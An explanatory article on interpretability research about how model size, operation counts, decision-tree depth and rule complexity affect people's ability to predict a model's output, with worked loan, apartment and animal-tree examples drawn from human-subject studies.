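# How model size and explanation complexity affect people's ability to predict a model's output

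## Predicting a model's output by hand

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as approval or refusal. Interpretability research studies how people come to understand why a model returns the outputs it does. One way to test that understanding is simulation, in which a person looks at an input, usually along with the model or an explanation of it, and works out what the model will return. Experimenters have varied the size and structure of the model or explanation and measured how accurately and quickly people simulate the model. The results do not all support the assumption that people understand small models better, an assumption that often leads developers to shrink their models.

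### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined the two tasks that most of this work uses. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. Some experimenters also run the task without an explanation as a baseline. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong. For example, a person who predicts that a model will approve a loan applicant is correct if it does, even if the applicant later defaults. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must find what would have to change for the model to return a different one.

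A questionnaire in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) gives both tasks to people with and without machine learning experience. The model labels short clips of five consecutive student actions. In the forward task, participants predict whether the model would give a certain clip the label. In the counterfactual task, they see a list of edits, such as removing one code from the fourth action, and pick the one that would change the prediction. In other studies, the experimenters choose the edit and ask participants what would happen to the output.

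Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give the usual reason for testing people this way, which is that someone who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs probably understands why it behaves as it does. But a person can also follow a worksheet to the right answer without knowing why the numbers on it are what they are. Predicting a model's output by hand also has direct uses. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, imagine a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney may want to check that the score follows from the client's details, and then argue about how much a small change in those details would move it.

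In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already proposed the strictest version of this idea, in which a person fully understands a model only if they can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that the limits of human cognition narrow the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with a great many features, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

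The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* raises an objection: a person can step through only those models that perform at or below human level, so the definition misses much of what AI alignment researchers want to understand. That seems right for large neural networks, but how well a model performs is separate from how long its calculation takes. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites classic research on judgment in which simple weighted sums did well against informal rules, and anyone can work out a short weighted sum by hand.

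Nobody could step through a language model's calculations by hand, so researchers test whether people can predict its output without doing them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants, and other language models standing in for them, use a model's explanations to predict its outputs on altered questions. Simulating a model here means anticipating its answer, whereas in most of the experiments on model size it means something closer to Lipton's idea of stepping through the calculations.

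### What counts as size

Four forms of model and explanation recur in the experiments, and "size" counts something different in each.

A linear model multiplies each feature (an input variable, such as income) by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant. For a yes-or-no output, it compares the total with a cut-off. The model's size is the number of features with a nonzero weight.

A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions, such as whether income is above $50,000, that leads to an answer at a leaf. Its size can mean the number of questions and leaves in the whole tree, or its depth, which is the number of questions on the longest path. Lipton noted that these two measures can differ. A full tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves, but a person using it answers only ten questions. Slack and colleagues measured the work of using a model by counting the arithmetic and true-or-false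 steps that a computer performs on one input. In their example, the same tree took 17 steps for an input that reached a leaf at depth five and 32 for one that reached a leaf at depth ten.

A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote decision sets for the food preferences of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. One such rule maps "calm, or nodding when it is sunny" to "spices, or vegetables with grains". Size here means the number of rules or the number of terms within a rule.

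A feature attribution gives each feature a signed score for how far it pushed one prediction up or down. In a linear model, each score is the feature's weight times its value, and the scores plus the constant add up to the output. For a black-box model, whose workings the person cannot see, some methods fit a simple model that imitates it near one input and take the scores from that simple model. A person who adds up those scores correctly has worked out the simple model's output, which may not match the black-box model's. The size of an attribution is the number of features with a score.

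Explanation complexity includes both size and structure, but these counts measure only size. Two decision sets of equal length can differ in how deeply their conditions nest, how often a condition repeats, and whether they introduce named intermediate concepts.

### A loan score with two features and with eight

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear model. The score starts at 300, adds 4 points for every thousand dollars of income and subtracts 30 for every missed payment in the past year. The lender approves anyone who reaches 450. An applicant who earns 60,000 dollars and has missed two payments scores 300 + (4 × 60) − (30 × 2) = 300 + 240 − 60 = 480, so the lender approves the application.

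Now the lender adds six features to the model. The applicant gains 35 points for seven years with the same bank, 24 for four years in the current job, and 26 for savings of 13,000 dollars. The applicant loses 66 points for debts of 22,000 dollars, 40 for five credit cards, and 45 for three recent credit applications. The score falls to 414, and the lender rejects the application.

| | Two features | Eight features |
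|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 2 | 8 |
| Additions and subtractions | 2 | 8 |
| Numbers to read | 5 | 17 |
| Numbers held in mind, adding each product at once | 2 | 2 |
| Numbers held in mind, working out all products first | 2 | 8 |
| Numbers to remember if the formula is out of sight | 4 | 10 |

The large score takes four times as many steps as the small one. Rawshan and colleagues, who built a computer model of how people use such explanations, assume one second for each number read and two for each mental calculation. At those speeds, the small score takes about 13 seconds and the large one about 49. Errors also become more likely. If a person had a 2 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, they would finish the small score without a mistake 92 percent of the time and the large one 72 percent.

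How much a person has to remember depends on the method. Someone who keeps a running total has to remember only the total and the latest product, however many features there are. Slack and colleagues gave participants a worksheet for a closely related model, so they didn't have to remember even those two numbers. Participants multiplied across each line, wrote the product in a blank box, and then added down the column. Time was still a constraint, and the researchers cut the largest number of features from a planned ten to five after seeing how long pilot participants took.

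People also skip steps. When Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud, some ignored features with small effects and only estimated the rest, and others used little more than the sign of each weight and whether the value looked high or low. When the total was near the cut-off, one said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". In the loan example, someone who uses only the three largest products (income, debts and missed payments) gets 414, the same as the full score, because the other five happen to cancel. If those five had all had the same sign, the shortcut would have been off by 170 points. So the number of features limits how much work a person might do, but they may do much less.

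Counterfactual questions, such as how much more income the refused applicant would need for approval, require different arithmetic. The applicant is 36 points short, and each extra thousand dollars of income adds 4 points, so an extra 9,000 dollars would be enough. If the person already knows the score, this takes one subtraction and one division, the same as in a model with two features. If they know only that the applicant was refused, they first have to add up the points for all eight features.

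### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is where people hold and manipulate items while they reason. Without rehearsal, its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review of memory research. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) estimated that it holds about seven items, though he suspected that the recurrence of seven across different tasks was a coincidence. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four.

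Miller's more lasting point was that people can group several elements into one familiar unit, a chunk, and remember the chunk instead of its parts. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember as nine letters but easy as CIA, FBI and NSA. Memory span still varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of around eight digits, nearly six concrete words and only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Chen and Cowan kept people from rehearsing, those people recalled about three chunks whatever the length of the list.

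Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, draws the consequence for tasks: performance suffers when the demands of a task exceed what working memory can handle. Part of the demand comes from the problem itself and part from the way someone has laid it out. For simulation, this predicts that size should hurt most when people must hold the parts in mind together, as when they work out eight products before adding or recall a formula they can no longer see. With the model on the page and a running total, size should mainly cost time and add chances to slip. The theory also predicts that grouping should help, though only where the group does some work in the calculation. A loan officer may see heavy debts and repeated credit applications as one thing, an overstretched borrower, but the loan formula has no weight for overstretched borrowers,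 so the officer still has two products to work out. (The decision-set experiments use a narrower definition of a chunk, as a combination of input conditions treated as one concept.)

The memory research does not establish a maximum model size. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) proposes that a person of normal cognition can grasp a linear regression with at most two variables, or a tree of depth two with four leaves. The larger loan score exceeds that limit, though anyone with a pencil could work it out in a few minutes. The limit makes more sense for models that people must understand at a glance.

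### Accuracy, time and difficulty

Experimenters record three measures, the first of which is accuracy, the share of correct answers. When the output is a number, such as the price of an apartment, they instead record simulation error, the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the person's guess of it. When the output is yes or no, random guessing is right half the time on average. Slack and colleagues therefore balanced their inputs so that always answering yes, or always answering that a change made no difference, would also score 50 percent.

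The second measure is response time. Lage and colleagues counted the seconds between a question appearing and the participant submitting an answer. They used only correct answers and subtracted each participant's own average so that slow workers did not distort the comparison. The third measure is rated difficulty, which their participants gave from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) before learning whether they were right. Ratings are easy to collect but cannot replace measures of performance. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them predict the model's output.

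Accuracy and time are not independent, because people can buy one with the other. The model by Rawshan and colleagues expresses this in two formulas from research on quick decisions. Let e stand for how clearly the evidence favours the right answer, a for the effort a person chooses to spend, and s for the noise in their thinking. Then:

- probability of a correct answer ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−2ae/s²))
- expected time ≈ (a/e) × tanh(ae/s²)

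With e at 0.5 and s at 1, raising the effort from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from 73 to 88 percent and more than triples the time. Doubling the effort again raises accuracy to 98 percent and takes two and a half times as long. People can therefore predict a harder model just as accurately if they take more time.

Whether complexity affects people's speed or their accuracy depends on the instructions they are given. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and found that extra complexity affected response time but had no significant effect on accuracy. In their pilot studies, participants under time pressure guessed rather than risk leaving a question unanswered. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) first used computational proxies for people and then tested human participants. Under time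 pressure, sparse explanations, which involve fewer operations, were best for predicting the model's output. Without time pressure, they were no better than explanations that followed the model more faithfully. An experiment that reports only accuracy or only time can therefore miss an effect of size.

### Why developers shrink models

Developers usually control model size with a regularizer, a penalty on complexity added during training. Training then minimizes prediction error plus a constant times some measure of complexity, and a larger constant yields a simpler model. Lasso regression, Lipton's example, penalizes the absolute size of the weights in a linear model, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and drops those features. Applied to the loan score, it might remove several of the six added features, if they reduced prediction error by less than they increased the penalty. Too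 strong a penalty produces a model that is easy to follow but predicts badly, so developers want only as much simplicity as people need.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues observe that people will find a decision set with 5,000 rules much harder to simulate than one with five. It is less clear what to penalize and by how much. A developer can limit the number of rules in a decision set, the terms in each rule or the overlap between rules. For a tree, they say it is unclear whether reducing the number of nodes matters more than shortening the average path. They add that psychology suggests some limit exists, but that only experiments with people can settle how sparse a model should be.

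According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, good practice requires that studies with human participants have already shown that a particular kind of sparsity helps before a researcher presents sparser models as more interpretable. Lage and colleagues looked for such evidence and found conflicting studies. In some, people had more trouble simulating longer models, while in others larger models were more interpretable.

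## The case for fewer features and fewer steps

On the simplest view, every extra part makes a model harder to simulate, because each added step takes time and gives people another chance to make a mistake or give up. If this is right, people should simulate a small model more accurately than a large one, even when both give the same outputs, and should take longer as the number of steps grows.

Two experiments offer the strongest evidence for this view. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues changed the number of features in a model that priced apartments while keeping its predictions the same. Slack and colleagues counted the steps in three types of model and compared the counts with people's accuracy and speed.

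### Pricing apartments with two features or eight

In the online apartment experiments, lay participants guessed the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with help from a machine-learning model. Each apartment had eight features: square footage, numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, maintenance fee, days on the market, and distances from the subway and from a school. An earlier version of the paper, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), circulated as a preprint under the same title.

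The researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups had a model that used only bathrooms and square footage, the two features that best predict price, and two had a model that used all eight features. In each pair, one group saw a transparent model with its weights on the screen, and the other saw a black box, which showed the features but not how the model used them. The fifth group estimated prices without a model, so the simulation results compare only the other four groups, 998 people in all.

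Models with different numbers of features usually make different predictions, so if people struggled with the larger model, the cause could be its predictions instead of its size. To rule this out, the researchers first fitted the two-feature model to real sales and rounded its weights. They then built the eight-feature model by keeping the two-feature model's constant and its weights for bathrooms and square footage, and fitting only the six remaining weights. Both models explained 82 percent of the variation in sale prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and the researchers picked apartments for which the two rounded predictions matched, so all four groups saw the same apartments with the same predictions. Every group also saw all eight features of each apartment, even if its model used only two.

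Participants first read instructions, which explained the model in plain English only to the groups with a transparent one. Participants with a model also had to answer a question about how many features it used. All participants then practised on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price themselves and learned the actual price. In the test, they saw twelve new apartments and guessed the model's prediction for each on a slider from zero to $3 million, with the model still in view. They then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The last two apartments had odd layouts that led the model to overprice them, and the simulation results come from the other ten.

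### One apartment, worked out both ways

The two-feature model is short enough to write on one line:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The instructions gave participants the first weight and the constant in words. The predictions that the researchers list for their apartments fit a weight of $1,000 per square foot, and they also determine the other six weights in the eight-feature model, which appear in the table below. The table uses one of the ten test apartments, which has two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, and sold for $1.7 million.

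| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 | $350,000 | $700,000 |
| Square footage | 1,240 | $1,000 | $1,240,000 |
| Constant | | | −$260,000 |
| **Two-feature prediction** | | | **$1,680,000** |
| Bedrooms | 2 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Total rooms | 4.5 | −$25,000 | −$112,500 |
| Days on the market | 14 | −$200 | −$2,800 |
| Maintenance fee | $906 | −$110 | −$99,660 |
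| Miles from the subway | 0.178 | $100,000 | $17,800 |
| Miles from a school | 0.225 | $100,000 | $22,500 |
| **Eight-feature prediction** | | | **$1,685,340** |

Both predictions round to $1.7 million. The six extra features contribute as much as $180,000 each, but together they change the total by only $5,340. Across the ten test apartments, they never changed it by much more than $75,000. Someone with the eight-feature model who ignored all six would therefore have simulated it about as well as someone who worked through every line. Stopping partway was riskier, since someone who quit after adding the bedrooms would have guessed $1.86 million. Participants could not have known in advance that the extra terms would cancel, and a weight of $90,000 per bedroom looks important.

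### Simulation error in the four groups

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared the four groups' average simulation error. They then repeated the experiment with 750 new participants, in case people had struggled only because New York prices were unfamiliar. This time they divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to typical American prices, and scaled the weights to match.

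| Group | New York prices | Prices divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent, two features | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Transparent, eight features | $261,000 | $26,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $22,000 |

People with the transparent two-feature model simulated it best, as the researchers had predicted before collecting data. The difference between this group and the other three combined was far larger than chance would produce (t = −12.06 in the first experiment and −10.41 in the repeat, with p below 0.001 in both). Among people who could see the weights, going from two features to eight roughly doubled the simulation error, from about 11 percent of the average apartment price of $1.2 million to about 22 percent.

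Even the best group's average error was $132,000, and the rounding of the predictions could account for at most about $27,000. Many of these participants must have estimated the answer or made mistakes, although the calculation involved two multiplications and the formula was on the screen. They received a flat $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to use a calculator. The experiments therefore measure how well people simulate a model with the effort they choose to make, more than how well they could do it if they tried.

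The number of features also made some difference when people could not see the weights. In the first experiment, error was $33,000 higher with the eight-feature black box than with the two-feature one. Neither group had a formula, so both had to guess from the ten practice apartments, and knowing that only two features mattered probably helped. In the repeat, the gap was $2,000, which is proportionally smaller and could easily be chance.

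### When showing the weights made simulation harder

The advantage of seeing the weights depended on how many there were. Compared with people who had the black box, people who saw the weights had an error $74,000 lower with two features but $22,000 higher with eight. The transparent eight-feature model was the hardest of the four to simulate in both experiments.

The researchers had not predicted this result. They tested it afterwards by comparing the transparent eight-feature group with the other three groups combined, and found a clear difference in both experiments (t = 7.96 and t = 7.23). But the other three include the transparent two-feature group, which did far better than everyone else, so the test could show a large difference even if the transparent eight-feature model was no harder to predict than the black boxes.

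The published averages and test results imply that the difference between any two groups in the first experiment has a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of roughly $10,000. The transparent eight-feature group's error was $55,000 higher than that of the two-feature black-box group, or about five standard errors, but only $22,000 higher than that of the eight-feature black-box group, or about two. In the repeat, the gap between the two eight-feature groups was about three standard errors. A gap of two standard errors in a comparison chosen after seeing the data would not be convincing alone, but the gap between the eight-feature groups appeared again in a new sample, so it is probably real. It is also much smaller than the gap between the two transparent models.

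People who saw a black box guessed the model's output better than people who saw its eight weights, probably because the two groups were doing different tasks. The black-box group had seen ten apartments with the model's predictions and could guess a new apartment's price by comparing it with those. Such guesses may be imprecise, but they will rarely be wildly wrong. People who saw the weights could try to calculate the price and make a mistake partway through. In the worked example, adding the maintenance fee instead of subtracting it would make the answer almost $200,000 too high.

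The researchers suggest that information overload was the cause. They mean visual overload, in which a crowded display draws attention away from what matters, not an overloaded working memory. They did not record how participants reached their guesses, so the data don't show whether the cause was overload, arithmetic mistakes, or participants giving up on the calculation.

A smaller experiment that the team ran while designing a follow-up gives some further evidence that people can easily learn two weights. For each apartment, participants estimated the price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. People with the transparent two-feature model made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions than other participants' were, although they had not yet seen the prediction for that apartment (t = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these participants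 had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying them. The evidence is indirect because the researchers asked participants for their own estimates, not to simulate the model.

The small transparent model helped people only with simulation. They did not follow its predictions more closely or get better at correcting its mistakes.

### Counting the steps

The number of features is a poor measure of size for comparing different types of model. A decision tree may ask ten questions about two features, and a neural network may combine the same two features many times. Slack and colleagues therefore compared models by their operation count, the number of steps a computer performs on one input. Before running the study, they predicted that people would take longer and make more mistakes as this count rose.

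They rewrote each model's prediction code in plain Python and tracked every instruction as it ran, counting arithmetic operations separately from true-or-false ones. At each question in a decision tree, the program fetches a value (which they count as arithmetic), checks whether it has reached a leaf, and compares the value with a threshold. That makes three operations per question, and their totals imply two more at the leaf, so the count for a leaf at depth d is 3d + 2.

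In their example tree, this gives 17 operations (6 arithmetic and 11 true-or-false) for the input that reaches a leaf after five questions, and 32 (11 arithmetic and 21 true-or-false) for the input that needs ten. A person using the tree would make only five or ten comparisons, because nobody needs a separate step to notice that a branch has ended. Even so, the count grows almost in proportion to the person's work. It is also correctly lower for the input that is easier to follow, while the size of the whole tree would be the same for both.

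The models that participants worked with came from four synthetic datasets with meaningless variable names, so nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject. Two of the datasets had two features, one had three and one had five. In all but one of the two-feature datasets, the researchers had rotated the data. Rotation generally makes a decision tree longer, because each question can test only one feature and the tree needs many questions to follow a slanted boundary. On each dataset, the researchers trained three models that gave yes-or-no answers:

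- A decision tree, which participants saw as a flow chart.
- A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features like a linear model and then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Participants answered yes if it was above 0.5.
- A small neural network, in which each node computes a weighted sum, replaces it with zero if it is negative and passes the result to the next layer. The layers had three nodes each.

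For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet with one multiplication per line. For the neural network, they used the same kind of worksheet for each node, with one page per layer. A logistic regression with five features required five multiplications, while the network worksheet shown in the paper required 18 for two features.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific and paid them $3.50 each. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had really tried. Each person worked with one model of each type, in random order and on a different dataset each time. Participants first did a forward simulation. They then saw the same input with one value slightly changed and had to give the new output, a counterfactual simulation that Slack and colleagues call "what if" local explainability. Participants could see their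 earlier calculations during this second task but had no blanks for redoing them.

### Correct answers by type of model

| Correct out of 930 | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right about a quarter of the time. Participants beat guessing in five of the six single tasks, even after a strict correction for 28 statistical tests. The exception was counterfactual simulation of the neural network, where their 54 percent accuracy could easily be due to chance.

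Decision trees were clearly the easiest on both tasks. Logistic regression was easier than the neural network on counterfactual simulation, but on forward simulation the difference (592 correct answers versus 556) was not statistically significant. Slack and colleagues see the results as support for the common belief that trees and logistic regressions are easier to interpret than neural networks.

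The percentages overstate how many people could do the tasks, because they include lucky guesses. If everyone either worked out the answer correctly or guessed at random, 77 percent correct means that about 54 percent worked out the decision tree. The same calculation gives about 27 percent for the logistic regression and 20 percent for the neural network. These figures are rough, since people who attempt a calculation and make mistakes are not guessing at random. Still, they suggest that most participants could not reliably simulate a logistic regression with at most five features, even with a line-by-line worksheet. The researchers suspect that some participants never understood the logistic regression and neural network tasks, despite saying they had tried.

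### More operations took more time

Participants took longer on both tasks as the number of operations increased, and the increase was clearest on forward simulation. This was to be expected, since the worksheets asked them to perform the operations one by one. They took much longer on neural networks than on the other models, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a single network. Slack and colleagues conclude that nobody could simulate such a network when short of time.

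Participants spent much less time on the counterfactual question than on the forward one, which suggests that they did not run the whole model again. With a logistic regression, they can take a good shortcut. If one value falls by 4 and its weight is 0.2, the total falls by 0.8, and they only need to check whether it crosses the cut-off. With a neural network, the change may pass through several nodes, some of which may switch to or from zero. This could explain why accuracy on the network fell from 60 to 54 percent while accuracy on the logistic regression barely moved.

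The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the study's opening summary suggests. The researchers report there that accuracy falls as the number of operations rises, but their detailed results show a clear decline only for decision trees. They found no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. Besides participants' confusion, they suggest this could be either because the operation counts for these models covered a narrower range or because the number of operations matters less for them than for trees.

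People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations. The study included no other type of model with that many operations, because the researchers thought a tree or regression of that size would be too big to display. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the failures.

A survey error also removed some of the data for decision trees. It ended the session early for anyone who received two of the eight inputs on one dataset, and the results omit those inputs. This is unlikely to have changed the trend much, but it affects the model type that provides the best evidence on accuracy.

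### From two sizes to a general rule

Both experiments support the view that smaller models are easier to simulate, but neither establishes how fast the difficulty grows. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only two sizes, and many different curves could pass through two points. If error rose in a straight line from $132,000 at two features to $261,000 at eight, each extra feature would add about $21,500, and error would be about $197,000 at five features. But error might also stay low up to four features and then jump, or rise steeply with the third feature and then level off. The difference matters to a developer choosing between three features and five. A jump would justify a firm limit on size, while a straight line would mean weighing each feature's contribution to accuracy against the same increase in error.

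Slack and colleagues tested sizes in between, with logistic regressions of two, three and five features, and found no clear fall in accuracy. This is compatible with the apartment result because their participants had a worksheet and the apartment participants did not. A worksheet turns a long calculation into a series of short ones, so extra features mostly add time. Without one, people may drop terms or lose the running total, and extra features then reduce accuracy. Similarly, more complex explanations in the decision-set experiments slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy. Neither the Slack study nor the apartment study compared people with and without a worksheet, so this explanation fits the results but remains untested.

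The eight-feature apartment model also differed from the two-feature model in more than size. It required harder arithmetic, such as multiplying 906 by 110, where the two-feature model required multiplying by 1,000. Some of its weights also run against common sense, since more total rooms lower the predicted price, and so does a shorter walk to the subway. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that participants may have thought the negative weight for rooms was a mistake, and that people might have found another pair of features more natural than bathrooms and square footage. They were concerned that this affected how much people trusted the model. It could also affect simulation, because people who estimate from their own sense of what makes an apartment valuable will be wrong wherever the model departs from it. An experiment that varied the number of features while keeping the weights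 equally simple and sensible would show how much of the doubled error comes from size alone.

The operation-count study's comparison of model types has a similar problem. Participants saw decision trees as diagrams and the other two models as pages of sums, so the trees' advantage could come from the type of model, the form of display, the kind of arithmetic or the number of operations. To follow a tree, a person checks whether −80 is below a threshold. To work through a logistic regression, they multiply −218 by 0.2, add up the results and put the total through a formula with an exponent. The worksheet suggested using Google's search bar for that last step. An operation count treats a comparison and a multiplication as equal, but most people find multiplication harder. The researchers suggest that logistic regressions and neural networks had similar results on forward simulation because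 their displays were so similar, which implies that display matters a good deal.

The cleanest evidence that more steps reduce accuracy therefore comes from comparisons among decision trees, where the display and the kind of step stayed the same. But here too, the operation count did not vary on its own. Inputs with high counts tended to come from datasets that produced larger trees, so people who had to answer more questions were often also looking at a more crowded diagram. The operation count covers only the path an input takes through the tree, not the branches a person has to look past to follow it, so two trees with the same count can differ in how easy they are to follow.

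## The case that structure matters more than length

A person using a decision tree reads only the branch that their input follows, so a large tree can be quick to use and a smaller one slow. On this view, the number of parts in a model is a poor guide to how hard it is to simulate, because difficulty depends on the path a question requires and on how the model combines its parts. If so, two questions about the same tree should take different times to answer. Rewriting a model should also change how quickly people can simulate it, even if its outputs stay exactly the same.

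### How short a rule can become

In the 1960s, psychologists asked why some categories are easier for people to learn than others. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed an answer for Boolean concepts, which are categories defined by a logical rule over yes-or-no features. He defined a concept's Boolean complexity as the length of the shortest formula that picks out the same members, counting each mention of a feature as one.

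Suppose that an amoeba has large or small nuclei, dark or light nuclei, and one nucleus or two. That makes eight kinds of amoeba, and a species might include four of them. Listing any four in full takes 12 mentions of a feature, but one mention is enough if the species consists of all the amoebas with large nuclei. If its members are those whose nuclei are either large and dark or small and light, the shortest formula has four mentions. If its members are those with none, or exactly two, of the properties "large", "dark" and "two nuclei", the shortest formula Feldman found has ten.

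There are six such patterns, and their shortest formulas have 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 mentions. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found that people learned the first pattern most easily, then the second, then the next three about equally well, and had the most trouble with the last. Ranking the patterns by Feldman's numbers gives the same order, although the uncompressed lists all have the same length.

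He then tested 41 types of concept with three or four features on 215 people. Participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study all the possible amoebas at once, with the members of the species in the top half of the screen and the rest in the bottom half. The amoebas then appeared one at a time, and participants judged whether each belonged to the species. The share of correct judgments fell steadily as Boolean complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together, complexity and labelling explained about half of the variation in performance, and Feldman attributes the rest to strategies he did not identify.

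Fass and Feldman (2002) later found, in *Categorization Under Complexity*, that description length also accounted well for how people learned a range of regular and irregular two-dimensional categories. According to the review *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, people's ability to learn a concept depends heavily on its intrinsic complexity.

Participants in these experiments never saw a rule and had to find a pattern in examples, then work from memory, whereas a person who simulates a transparent model has the rule in front of them, at whatever length the developer wrote it. If a model lists four kinds of amoeba in full when "large nuclei" would do, the reader has 12 items to check unless they notice the shortcut. Finding the shortest formula is hard even for a computer, and Feldman had to use approximate methods. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published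 with the study, Chater (2000) called the result important within the restricted domain of Boolean concepts and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of learning.

Boolean complexity is still a length, so Feldman's result does not make length irrelevant. But two patterns can have the same raw number of terms, the measure developers usually use, even when people grasp one immediately and can barely learn the other.

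### Ninety-eight questions about animal trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) describe a survey that comes much closer to simulation, in which people answered questions about decision trees that stayed on the screen. They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects, and chose animals so that nobody would need specialist knowledge. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, with two to four branches at each branching point.

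They also varied question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer a question about the tree. Nobody had tested its effect before. Unlike tree size, question depth can differ between questions about the same tree.

The survey had six parts. In four of them, the researchers measured performance:

| Task | What the person did | Questions | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
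| Classify | Worked out which class the tree gives an animal | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which of the animal's features would have to change, or stay the same, for the tree to give a different class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found a property that is unusual for a class, such as a bird that cannot fly | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

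Classifying is forward simulation, and explaining is a form of counterfactual simulation. In the other two parts, people rated 11 trees and compared eight pairs side by side.

Sixty-nine people took part, but 17 of them answered only the classify questions, so the other results come from 52 people, of whom 26 were computing students who had taken a course that covered data mining, 19 were data-mining experts and 7 were other IT specialists. This group was much better prepared than the crowd workers in the apartment and operation-count experiments, which helps explain why they made so few mistakes when classifying. Experience mattered even within the group, as the experts got 96 percent of the explain questions right and the students 83 percent.

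### One tree, worked through

The survey's basic tree has seven leaves. An earlier paper on the pilot survey, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, gives it in full:

1. Does the animal give milk? If so, it is a mammal. If not, go on.
2. Does it have feathers? If so, it is a bird. If not, go on.
3. Does it have fins? If so, it is a fish. If not, go on.
4. Does it have a backbone? If so, go to 5a. If not, go to 5b.
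5. (a) Does it live in water? If so, it is an amphibian, and if not, a reptile. (b) Does it fly? If so, it is an insect, and if not, a mollusc.

The researchers built the tree from 101 animals, which reach the leaves as follows:

| Leaf | Depth | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 1 | 41 |
| Bird | 2 | 20 |
| Fish | 3 | 13 |
| Amphibian | 5 | 5 |
| Reptile | 5 | 4 |
| Insect | 5 | 6 |
| Mollusc | 5 | 12 |

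To classify a cow, a person answers one question and can ignore the rest of the tree. To classify a frog, they answer five.

### Question depth and the number of leaves

To separate these influences, Piltaver and colleagues compared questions that differed by one step in a single property, with the others held fixed. Each person answered both questions in a pair, so differences in ability did not distort the comparison. On the classify questions, people took significantly longer to answer when question depth was greater in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the deeper question as more difficult in 16 of 18. No other property of the trees had such a consistent effect.

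Extra leaves also slowed people down and made questions feel harder, but only when the question was not trivial. Someone whose answer lay near the top of the tree could ignore the extra leaves at the bottom. The number of leaves came closer to question depth in importance on the validate and discover questions, which the researchers note require people to look through more of the tree. Depth and leaves had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell with question depth on every task except classifying, but never by a statistically significant amount.

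The effect of question depth on the explain questions was partly mechanical, because people had to make one menu selection for each level. The researchers estimated in the pilot that each selection took 1 to 2.5 seconds, so five levels could add several seconds of clicking. The classify questions are better evidence because they required only one selection at any depth. The 18-person pilot gave a similar ranking. Question depth correlated with performance at 0.61 to 0.94 across the four tasks, while the number of leaves correlated with answer times at 0.42 to 0.66.

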